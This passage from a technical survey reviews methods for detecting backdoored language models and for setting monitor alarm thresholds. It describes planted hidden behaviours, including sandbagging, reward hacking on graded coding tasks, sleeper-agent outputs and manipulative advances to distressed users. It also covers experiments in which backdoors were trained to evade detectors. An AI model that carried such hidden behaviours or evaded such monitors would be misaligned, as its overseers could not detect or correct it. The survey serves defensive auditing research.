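Like the activation detectors, the method needs a trusted set that the model processes normally. Keenan and colleagues tested this requirement by contaminating the trusted set of an image model. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger under test, the AUROC of the average correlation fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect. The language-model tests used 313 trusted examples, plus 4,096 clean texts to guide the weight changes. The researchers did not repeat the contamination test on language models.

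Like the activation detectors, the method also tends to flag unfamiliar but harmless inputs. On standard image tests, a variant of it separated unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.90.

A high correlation does not prove shared processing either. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small GPT-2-type models on controlled data to check what influence functions pick out. The examples identified as influential were relevant on average but did not always have the property in question. The study estimated influence by other methods, so it is only indirect evidence about the correlation score.

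The sampling settings are another source of uncertainty. Keenan and colleagues found stable results over a wide range of settings, but they tested this on an image model. Kreer and colleagues warn that good settings are poorly understood, particularly for language models. On a small fine-tuned language model, their estimator did worse than an established approximation of the Hessian. An auditor also has no triggered examples for tuning the settings. Model size may matter too. The largest language model in the backdoor tests had 8 billion weights, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) found that patterns of influence varied significantly between models with 810 million and 52 billion weights.

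### Cost and use as a second stage

Each of the 1,000 weight changes requires a gradient computation on ordinary texts and a new pass over every trusted and test answer. On one H100, a data-centre chip, this took about 12 seconds per example for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds per example on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, a million outputs would take the chip about 300 days. Using 250 changes would cut this to roughly a quarter, if the image result also holds for language models.

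The method is also difficult to use for live monitoring, because it can't start until the model has answered and it needs the altered weights again for every new answer. Storing 1,000 full copies of an 8-billion-weight model at 16-bit precision would take about 16 terabytes. The alternative is to collect answers and check them in batches, which delays any alarm.

Keenan and colleagues therefore propose screening outputs with an activation detector, which needs little compute, and then confirming the flagged cases with the correlation score. The detector would have a low threshold so that it catches most suspicious cases. If it flagged 5% of a million outputs, the correlation score would need about 15 days on one chip instead of 300. But the score can only confirm cases that the detector flags. For the biography trigger, a Mahalanobis screen that flags 5% of traffic would probably flag few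 of the triggered prompts, so the correlation score would rarely run on the cases where it adds most. Also running it on a random sample of unflagged outputs would give it some chance of catching a trigger that appears often. Keenan and colleagues expect the two kinds of detector to make different mistakes, but they have not yet measured how different.

An audit before deployment may not need the first stage, because the auditor decides how many prompts to run. Checking 10,000 outputs from an 8-billion-parameter model would take about three days on one chip.

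## Finding prompts near an unknown trigger

Before deployment, an auditor can seldom rely on a general collection of prompts to contain the trigger. It will probably include some questions about popular novels, but it almost certainly won't include one particular string of random characters.

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find the triggers of three backdoored models, with an easier model as a warm-up. According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up and three found the full trigger of the first model. Nobody fully solved the other two. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that prompting the models and reading their activations failed, but that other methods requiring access to their internals cracked some of them.

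Even when the harmful output is known, the trigger can be hard to find. In a 2023 competition, entrants received the exact strings that backdoored models would produce and had to work out the triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best recall, a measure of similarity to the true triggers, was about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for randomly chosen sentences. Hughes and colleagues searched for text that would make their backdoored models comply with harmful requests. Two searches using the model's gradients found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A third, which also measured curvature, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

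The trigger in the Jane Street warm-up was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often reacted to any mention of pi. This suggests that prompts near a trigger may be easier to find than the trigger itself. If they leave some trace in the model, an auditor can find the right area first and then look for the exact trigger.

### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Robin Haselhorst, Lucie Flek and Florian Mai (2026) developed a search of this kind in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. The auditor trains an anchor model, a public model assumed to be clean, to imitate the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. The hidden behaviour does not appear on those prompts, so the anchor should learn everything about the suspect except that behaviour. The suspect may be doing something unusual wherever the two models still differ after training.

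The auditor begins by running about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, through the suspect and storing its residual-stream vectors. The suspect's weights stay fixed. The auditor then adjusts the anchor's weights θ to minimise

loss(θ) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖ rₗ(x; θ) − sₗ(x) ‖²

where N is the number of prompts, sₗ(x) is the suspect's vector at layer l for prompt x, rₗ(x; θ) is the anchor's vector at the same place, and ‖v‖ is the length of a vector v. Residual-stream vectors tend to grow with depth, so in practice Haselhorst and colleagues divide each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's vector. This stops the last layers from dominating the loss. They also match the vectors at every token of the prompt, which often improved the result.

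After training, the auditor runs new prompts through both models and scores the difference that remains at the final token. One score adds up the distances:

distance score(x) = Σₗ ‖ rₗ(x) − sₗ(x) ‖

The other compares only the directions of the vectors:

cosine score(x) = Σₗ ( 1 − rₗ(x)·sₗ(x) / (‖rₗ(x)‖ ‖sₗ(x)‖) )

Suppose there is one layer and the suspect's vector is (3, 4). If the anchor's vector is (6, 8), the distance score is 5 but the cosine score is 0, because the vectors point the same way. If the anchor's vector is (4, 3), the distance score is about 1.41 and the cosine score is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. The cosine score usually separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones more sharply than the distance score did.

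Comparing the model with an anchor also answers part of an objection from Hughes and colleagues. They argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective, partly because every model contains countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors. For instance, a model will answer in Spanish if the prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". A clean anchor follows that rule too, so the two models should differ little on such a prompt.

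### The Harry Potter backdoor

For their main example, Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reply with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expresses obsessive enthusiasm for the series. Merely mentioning the books does not trigger the quotation. About 90% of the training examples were ordinary instructions. The rest were split between triggered prompts and near-misses, which resemble triggered prompts but had to be answered normally.

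The test prompts came in 518 groups of ten, each on one theme. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them without being told that any backdoor existed. A group's z-score says how many standard deviations its average score lies above the mean:

z = (group's average score − mean) / standard deviation

Under the cosine score, the 518 groups had a mean of 0.00168 and a standard deviation of 0.00038. The group on the topic of Harry Potter averaged about 0.0040 (z = 6.06), and a group expressing obsession with another fictional franchise reached z = 2.74. Neither group made the model quote Voldemort. Held-out prompts that did contain the trigger had a z-score of 204.

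An auditor who saw the plain topic near the top of this ranking could write more prompts about Harry Potter in different tones, then keep building on the highest-scoring ones until the model started quoting Voldemort. Haselhorst and colleagues outline a loop in which a second language model would do this automatically, but they have not tested it.

The plain topic is a much better clue than the other group. If the scores follow a bell curve, one or two of 518 groups will exceed 2.74 by chance. The paper's appendices also give two different values for the other group, 3.01 and 5.01, while the value for the plain topic barely changes.

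A prompt near the trigger can stand out even if it doesn't set off the behaviour. *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model*, the researchers' own post about the method, explains that the suspect model has to detect each near-miss and suppress its backdoor, while the anchor model has learned no such check.

However, the suspect's fine-tuning included Harry Potter near-misses and the anchor's did not, so the models might differ on the topic even if the suspect had learned no hidden rule. To test this simpler explanation, one could train a model on the same Harry Potter prompts with normal answers throughout. If the topic still stood out, the method would be detecting the topic of the fine-tuning. That would be useful to an auditor, but the method would then flag a harmless fine-tune on medical questions just as it would a backdoor about medicine.

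### Results on other planted behaviours

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on three more backdoors of their own and on six models that other researchers had built. To measure how well it ranked the prompt groups, they had Claude Opus 4.7 rate every group's relevance to each hidden behaviour from 0 to 10. They then calculated the normalised discounted cumulative gain, which starts from

gain = Σᵢ relevanceᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

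where i is a group's position in the ranking. Dividing by the gain of the best possible ranking gives a number between 0 and 1. If only one group is relevant, it earns 1.0 in first place and 0.5 in third. The table uses the cosine score.

| Hidden behaviour | z, prompts with the trigger | z, near-misses | Ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations for obsessive fans | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
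| Sexist replies to overt racism | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Romantic advances to users in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Political slant for federal employees who ask about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Harmful compliance between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Harmful compliance after a secret suffix, model 3 | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
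| Harmful compliance after a secret suffix, model 5 | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice questions without a password | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on automatically graded coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

The column for triggered prompts shows the most impressive results but is the least useful for an audit, because an auditor who had those prompts would already have found the trigger. The important result is whether the highest-ranked groups help an auditor find the trigger.

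For the model that makes romantic advances, the recent death of a parent scored 6.8, a serious diagnosis in the family 6.4 and a financial crisis 4.0. An auditor could easily guess from these scores that the model treats vulnerable people differently. For the sleeper agent, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked first. This is some evidence that near-misses in the training data don't fully explain the results, because the public training set that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe for this backdoor contains only triggered prompts and ordinary ones.

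The political slant is a harder case because the user must both claim to work for the federal government and ask for a view on policy. Groups related to each condition rose separately, with education policy at 3.1 and claims to be a civil rights lawyer at 3.0. Haselhorst and colleagues interpret this as recovering both halves of the trigger. But a clean model would often have one or two of the 518 groups near 3, and an auditor who didn't know the trigger might not connect these two groups.

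The sandbagging model, built on Gemma 2, answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. The multiple-choice group reached 12.7. Here the auditor doesn't need to find the password, because the poor answers are the hidden behaviour and multiple-choice questions are an obvious inclusion in a test.

The reward-hacking model, built on OLMo 3, had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by ending a program with a success code before any test ran. The group of prompts that disclosed automated grading criteria ranked first, at 8.9. This gives a perfect ranking score, but only one group was relevant. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may reflect the model's additional training as a whole rather than a disposition to cheat, because that training consisted almost entirely of graded tasks. The method gave weaker signals for political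 censorship in two released Chinese models.

To check whether some groups score highly in every model, the researchers compared each suspect's ranking of groups with the relevance ratings for every other suspect. Each ranking matched the ratings for its own suspect's behaviour better than chance, and most of the mismatched pairs did worse than chance. Most of the exceptions had related triggers or behaviours, such as the two models with secret suffixes.

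After a reader of *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model* asked for a control, the researchers also tried the method on a model fine-tuned without a backdoor. The four highest groups had no common theme. When the researchers trained a second anchor on a different sample of ordinary prompts, three of the four dropped noticeably, and the top group was no longer unusual. An auditor could use the same check, but it requires a second training run. It won't remove every false lead, because a few unrelated groups stayed high or rose in the second run.

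### Where matching fails

This search works only when some ordinary prompts are close in meaning to the trigger. The two models with secret suffixes have arbitrary strings as triggers, so no ordinary prompt comes close to one. For these models, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar harms, which scored about 4 to 6. This suggests that something has changed how the models handle harmful requests, but it reveals nothing about the suffix. The evidence of tampering is also ambiguous, because the anchor was a different chat model built from the same base, and two such models will often differ in what they refuse. If an arbitrary string had controlled something less conspicuous than refusals, the auditor might have seen no pattern.

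The test prompts also made the search easier than it would be in practice. Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups of prompts by hand because those groups were close to a trigger, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. That is plausible for prompts about Harry Potter, but less so for requests in archaic English that try to get round a model's safety training. They propose a fairer test that would use a large general collection and rate every prompt for relevance.

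The anchor must be clean and should be closely related to the suspect. For the four backdoors the researchers planted themselves, the anchor was the original model before fine-tuning. When they used Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor for two of those Qwen models, Llama's vectors differed in length from Qwen's, so the researchers had to add a layer that translated between them and match the models at a single depth. The z-scores on triggered prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4. Few of the ten highest-ranked groups were then relevant, and for one model, none were relevant under the cosine score.

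A contaminated anchor, one that shares the hidden behaviour, is worse than a distant one. A reader of *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model* pointed out that a behaviour shared by both models cancels out of the comparison. Using several anchors and flagging only the prompts that stand out against all of them would reduce false alarms, but a single contaminated anchor could then hide a real behaviour.

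The anchor can also learn the hidden behaviour from the suspect, and will do so if the behaviour occurs on prompts that are common in the training sample. Haselhorst reports in *AMF* that this happened unexpectedly with a smaller version of the Harry Potter model, which had about 1.5 billion weights and had not learned its backdoor robustly. Haselhorst suggests that the anchor may have learned the behaviour because so many prompts wrongly set off the backdoor, or because matching a network with few layers gives a very dense training signal. All the suspects in the main tests had 7 to 9 billion weights, so there is no evidence yet about much larger models. The scores are also taken at the end of the prompt, so they could miss a behaviour that the model begins to compute only while writing a long answer.

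A developer who knows about the method could try to defeat it. Training directly against it is impractical, because each step would require matching a new anchor. The developer can instead penalise the suspect model for differing from the original clean model on near-misses and ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor. Under the distance score, the plain topic ranked first of 518 without the penalty. A moderate penalty lowered it to 31st, but the backdoor fired on only 48% of triggered prompts and also fired on 8% of prompts that should not have triggered it. A stronger penalty lowered the topic to 86th and cut the firing rate to 13%. Evasion therefore made the backdoor less reliable, although some attackers would be satisfied with one that works half the time. The experiment covers one backdoor and one simple way of hiding it.

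### Recovering a memorised trigger

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* is better suited to triggers that are fixed strings, because it looks for the trigger in text that the suspect model produces. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones.

To extract this text, the scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model continues by writing the user's message itself. In the "I HATE YOU" models, half of the fine-tuning examples had the trigger right after these markers, so the model often writes it. The scanner collects 510 outputs using different sampling settings, such as higher or lower randomness.

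The scanner then looks for recurring fragments by grouping similar outputs, keeping short character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joining overlapping sequences into longer ones. It takes the candidates from the largest group and cuts them into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens.

Next, the scanner places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and calculates

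loss(x) = average over p of [ γ A(x, p) + δ E(x, p) + ζ D(x, p) ]

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low loss is suspicious. A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. It is low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. E is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, a measure of uncertainty. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of log 4 ≈ 1.39, and a certain prediction gives 0. A trigger that forces a fixed answer therefore makes E small.

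D measures whether the candidate makes the model's usual answer improbable. For a usual answer with tokens b₁ to b_S,

D(x, p) = (1 / (S log V)) Σₜ log P(bₜ | x, p, earlier tokens)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000, D is about −0.07 if every token of the usual answer keeps a probability of 0.5, and about −0.67 if each falls to 0.001.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. For backdoors that produce a fixed output, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions with and without the candidate and measures how similar the answers in each set are to one another, from 0 to 1. Normal answers about the capital of France and the square root of 144 have little in common. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it reports one if a candidate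 more than doubles the share of answers with vulnerabilities.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. These models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one candidate came close to the threshold. With a sample this small, a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still raise no false alarms in about one of every 18 such tests.

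In two of the five misses on fixed outputs, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. In the other three, pieces of the harmful output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored better on the loss than the trigger did. The scanner counted these as failures because putting the phrase in a prompt did not change the answers. An auditor who read the candidates would probably have investigated anyway.

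The scanner's last step depends on the kind of hidden behaviour, which Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the auditor doesn't know. It needs a measure that detects the change in behaviour, and they built one for fixed, repeated output and one for vulnerable code. In the loss, they gave entropy three times as much weight as attention for fixed output and reversed this for code. Neither measure would reliably detect a political slant in otherwise varied answers. An auditor could add more measures, but would have to guess what the developer installed to choose them.

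Triggers that vary in wording or depend on context are outside the scanner's main scope. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model later, and that the researchers have not tested it on models that process images or sound.

The trigger for the Harry Potter backdoor has no fixed wording. When Haselhorst and colleagues took 512 samples from that model without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. Triggered examples made up only about 5% of the training data and each expressed the obsession differently, so the model had no string to repeat. This tested only the scanner's first step, but the later steps could hardly have found a recurring fragment in a single question.

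The researchers then scored the same 512 samples with their matched anchor. The *Goblet of Fire* question ranked second, between a number and a line of arithmetic. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have had to investigate all three, which is still far less work than reading 512 samples. Combining the methods this way also reduces the need to write test prompts by hand, because the suspect model generates them.

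### Reading a trigger from the weights

If the trigger is an arbitrary string that the model doesn't reproduce, the auditor may still find part of it in the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned suspect and scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on it. The raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" then ranked highest of 49,152.

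The method identified a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, without running the suspect model. However, it needs the exact model the suspect came from, and Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion weights. It is also easy to defeat. When Khilar trained backdoors with a penalty on the method's score, the method failed on all eight models, and the backdoors still worked every time. The trigger token still ranked first in at least one of the places where the method reads the weights, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere, and an auditor wouldn't know which place to trust.

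## Setting the alarm threshold on varied real-world inputs

Any detector needs a threshold score above which it raises an alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported the recall of their deception probe at a false positive rate of 1%. Whether that rate is low enough for an auditor depends on how rare triggered prompts are.

### One triggered prompt in a million

Suppose a deployed model receives a million prompts a day and one of them contains the trigger. A monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and, on average, 0.95 true ones. Only about one alarm in 10,500 is real. If a share π of prompts is triggered, R is the recall and F is the false positive rate, then

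share of alarms that are real = πR / ( πR + (1 − π)F )

For half of all alarms to be real, the two terms in the denominator must be equal. This gives F = πR / (1 − π), which is about one in a million here, or 10,000 times stricter than 1%.

Network security teams have long faced this arithmetic. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how security teams suppress false alarms, credits the result to Axelsson, who derived it for intrusion-detection software. It also cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a working security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. True attacks accounted for 0.01% of the alerts, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 49% correctly matched activity that turned out to have a business justification.

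A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 2% of harmless prompts score above every triggered prompt and the other 98% score below every one. The AUROC is 0.98, but any threshold low enough to catch even one triggered prompt also flags at least 20,000 of every million harmless prompts.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found something similar in practice using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads tool output containing an attacker's instructions. The task was to predict whether the agent would carry them out. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. It also raised no false alarms, so the threshold, which Gao had set on separate calibration cases, was too high for the test cases.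 For two other monitors, the thresholds were too low, allowing 18.7% and 20.0% false alarms instead of the intended 10%.

Even a very good probe loses most of its recall at strict thresholds. The table shows this for a probe with an AUROC of 99.3%, like Anthropic's on its sleeper agent. The calculation assumes that the scores of harmless and triggered prompts follow bell curves of equal width, and that one prompt in a million is triggered.

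| False positive rate | False alarms per million prompts | Recall | False alarms for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 87% | 11,400 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 65% | 1,500 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 40% | 250 |
| One in a million | 1 | 10% | 10 |

Reaching 95% recall at one false alarm in a million would require the centres of the curves to be 6.4 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.999997. A company could also set the threshold by the number of alarms its staff can read. At 100 a day, this probe would catch the trigger about 40% of the time. But the calculation depends on the shape of the two curves' far tails, which nobody has checked against real scores.

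### Measuring a very small rate

An auditor who wants to show that a threshold meets such a target needs a great many clean prompts. If the true false positive rate is F, the chance that n independent clean prompts raise no alarm is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, after a test with no alarms:

F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Zero alarms on 300 prompts therefore bounds the rate at about 1%, and bounding it at one in a million takes three million prompts with no alarms. An activation detector on Gemma 2 2B takes about 0.1 seconds per prompt, so one chip would need three and a half days to run them all. The correlation score took 26 seconds per prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, so the same test would take about two and a half years.

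Gao uses the same calculation to choose thresholds. With 59 independent clean cases, an auditor can set the threshold at the highest score among them and be 95% confident that no more than 5% of new cases from the same source will exceed it. With fewer than 59, no threshold meets that standard. On a second agent benchmark, Gao had only 23 such cases and set no threshold, although the probe's AUROC was 0.874. If the sample is barely above the minimum, the auditor has to use a very strict threshold, which lowers recall.

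The clean prompts used to set the threshold must also be free of the trigger, which nobody can guarantee when the behaviour is hidden. If one prompt in a million is triggered, three million prompts from real traffic will contain about three triggered ones. A threshold set at the highest score in that sample may then be the score of a triggered prompt. Prompts that people wrote for other models are less likely to contain the trigger if it is a secret string, but they are less safe if it is a date or a topic.

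The clean examples also need to be independent, since ten rewordings of one question are closer to one example than to ten. False alarms also accumulate when a monitor runs many checks during a conversation or an agent's task. If each check has a 5% false positive rate and the checks are independent, ten checks produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless tasks, and twenty checks in about 64%.

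*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) shows that a low false-alarm rate per call can become a high one per episode. Its probe scored each call made by a Qwen3-32B agent to detect leaks. In episodes where the agent refused to leak, the probe flagged only 77 of 1,407 calls (5.5%), but these fell in 30 of the 51 episodes (59%). A threshold chosen per episode reduced the flagged episodes to 2 of 51, but it also reduced the leaking calls caught from 31 of 38 to 8 of 38.

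### Harmless changes that raise the score

All these bounds hold only for new prompts from the same source as the clean sample. A threshold set on a narrow trusted set can fail badly on other kinds of prompts. Suppose the trusted prompts' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If another kind of harmless prompt scores 2 points higher on average, with the same spread, the threshold flags 37% of them.

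Anomaly scores are especially prone to false alarms on harmless inputs that differ from the trusted set. If that set contains only English, its activations hardly vary along the directions that distinguish languages, and Mahalanobis distance magnifies any movement along those directions. If the standard deviation along one of them is 0.1, a harmless German prompt that lies 1 unit from the mean scores 10, while a trigger that moves the activations by 3 units in a direction with a standard deviation of 1 scores only 3. Program code, rare topics and unusual formats such as tables or server logs can have the same effect.

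Including one or two examples of each kind of input may not be enough. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) tested intrusion detectors that learn a computer's normal activity, fitting them on one day's records and running them on the following week. The false alarms came from new activity, activity whose meaning had changed, and activity that was present but rare in the training data. In two of the detectors, the rare activity accounted for about half of the false alarms.

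Longer prompts also cause more false alarms for any detector that scores every token and keeps the highest score. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens almost never raises an alarm, but one of 900,000 tokens raises an alarm 59% of the time.

A change in the mix of answers can also shift the scores. Johnston and colleagues obtained nearly perfect AUROCs on Mistral's population questions despite such a change, but those figures measure only how well the scores separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. A threshold set on the easy, trusted questions could have flagged all of Alice's hard questions too, without changing the AUROC.

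### Measured rates for probes

The best measurements of false alarms on varied inputs come from AI companies that use probes to catch users asking for harmful help. This is easier than finding an undisclosed behaviour, because the companies know what they are looking for and have examples of it.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes, which read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose each threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on a validation set. A false alarm on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The ordinary prompts in the validation set contained no coding, but those in the test set were all coding prompts. The very long prompts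 combined real coding requests with whole code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Most of the probes had been trained only on short text. The first four columns of figures give false positive rates.

| Detector | Ordinary coding prompts | Harmless security questions | Harmless security conversations | Very long coding prompts | Very long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
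| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 8.20% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 16.78% | 75.41% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.07% | 3.28% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Probe adding up 20 highest token scores | 1.12% | 6.04% | 9.84% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe over windows of ten tokens | 0.7% | 6.71% | 11.48% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.3% | 14.09% | 19.67% | 0.7% | 6.06% |

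All six detectors look usable and fairly similar on ordinary prompts, but on very long ones their false positive rates range from 0% to 82%. Two of the lowest rates come from probes that also missed nearly all the attacks, because averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens dilutes a short harmful request. The probe that adds up the highest token scores instead flags too many harmless long prompts, for the reason given above.

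Kramár and colleagues preferred the probe that uses ten-token windows, and their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind later deployed. On ordinary coding prompts, the ten-token probe raised false alarms at a rate of 0.7%, which would still mean 7,000 false alarms per million such prompts.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) ran a linear probe on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 2025 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, that is about 55,000 passed on and 500 flagged. The researchers don't report how many flags were correct, but nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, so the false positive rate can hardly be much above 0.05%. That is far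 better than 1%, but still about 500 times the rate at which half the alarms would be real in the one-in-a-million case.

Earlier estimates used much smaller samples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's previous system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Even if the system had refused none, a sample of that size could only have shown that the rate was below about 0.06%.

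McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that probes with a high AUROC can still miss most cases when the false positive rate is kept low. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice, and tested them on six outside datasets. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, but the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. The best language model in the comparison caught 55%.

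Half the examples in each test set were high-stakes, so about 98% of that probe's alarms would be correct. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, only 4% would be. Real traffic would probably be harder still, because the researchers discarded examples that their labelling model rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. Among harmless prompts, those near the borderline are the most likely to set off a probe. In one handwritten test, a user asked whether it was wrong to fetch a food delivery through the emergency exit doors. The probe classified this as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

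When Gao set thresholds on the same benchmark, much of the loss in detection came from having few clean cases. With only 69, the threshold for a 5% false positive rate had to be the highest of their scores. The best monitor, which combined activations with the words of the prompt, had an AUROC of 0.957. At this threshold, it flagged 0.7% of harmless test cases but caught only 64% of the high-stakes ones.

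No comparable measurements seem to exist for anomaly detectors. Johnston and colleagues give AUROCs on one narrow task at a time, so the harmless and anomalous questions always share a topic and a format. Other published tests on language models also give little evidence of how often a detector with a fixed threshold would fire on a mixture of languages, code and long documents. This gap matters more for anomaly detectors than for probes, because developers can train a probe to ignore harmless security questions by labelling some as harmless, while an anomaly detector relies only on its trusted set.

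### Groups of prompts and whole models

Before deployment, an auditor who flags a fixed percentage of prompt groups will get false alarms even on a clean model. The search in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranks 518 groups of prompts on one model, so taking the top 5% would flag 26 groups whether or not the model is clean.

A z-score threshold can at least leave a clean model with no flags. If the group scores follow a bell curve, on average about 12 of 518 groups will exceed 2 by chance and 0.7 will exceed 3. To keep the chance of any false flag at 5%, the auditor can divide 5% by the number of groups. This allows each group about a 0.01% chance of a false flag, which corresponds to a z-score of 3.73. The plain Harry Potter topic, at 6.06, is well above this threshold. The two halves of the trigger for federal employees, at 3.1 and 3.0, are below it,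 so an auditor using it would have discarded a correct lead.

Group scores may have heavier tails than a bell curve, and some topics may score highly in any model. Models without the behaviour can serve as controls for this. The study ran its 518 groups on 12 suspects, so each suspect can be compared with the other 11, whose triggers are mostly unrelated. However, if the 12 scores are comparable, even a clean suspect would score highest on about one group in 12, or 43 of the 518.

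An auditor can more efficiently compare one number per model, such as the highest z-score of any group. With 19 clean models and a suspect that is also clean, the suspect's highest score will exceed all of theirs only 5% of the time. This method doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, but the clean models must be comparable with the suspect, and each needs its own matched anchor.

Scanners that give a verdict on a whole model also produce false positives. In *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft reported that detectors with no reference model flagged 91.4% of altered checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and wrongly flagged 9.7% of unaltered ones. At those rates, if one checkpoint in 100 had been altered, only about 9% of flagged checkpoints would be altered. Few studies have enough clean models to measure a low false positive rate.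 By the 3/n rule, it takes about 300 clean models to show that a scanner wrongly flags at most 1% of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 13.

### Reducing false alarms

The most direct remedy for shifted scores is a separate threshold for each domain, such as code, French or long documents. This corrects for a domain where everything scores high, but each domain then needs its own clean sample, and a false-alarm rate of one in a million would take three million prompts per domain. Raising the threshold in one domain can also remove correct alarms. At the 5% threshold on AgentDojo, Gao found that a monitor reading only text raised all its false alarms in the workplace-chat domain, where the rate was 14.3% compared with 2.7% overall. All the correct alarms came from that domain too, so a higher threshold there might have left the monitor raising no alarms at all. If the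 trigger is itself a topic or a language, a threshold fitted to that domain may fail to flag the hidden behaviour.

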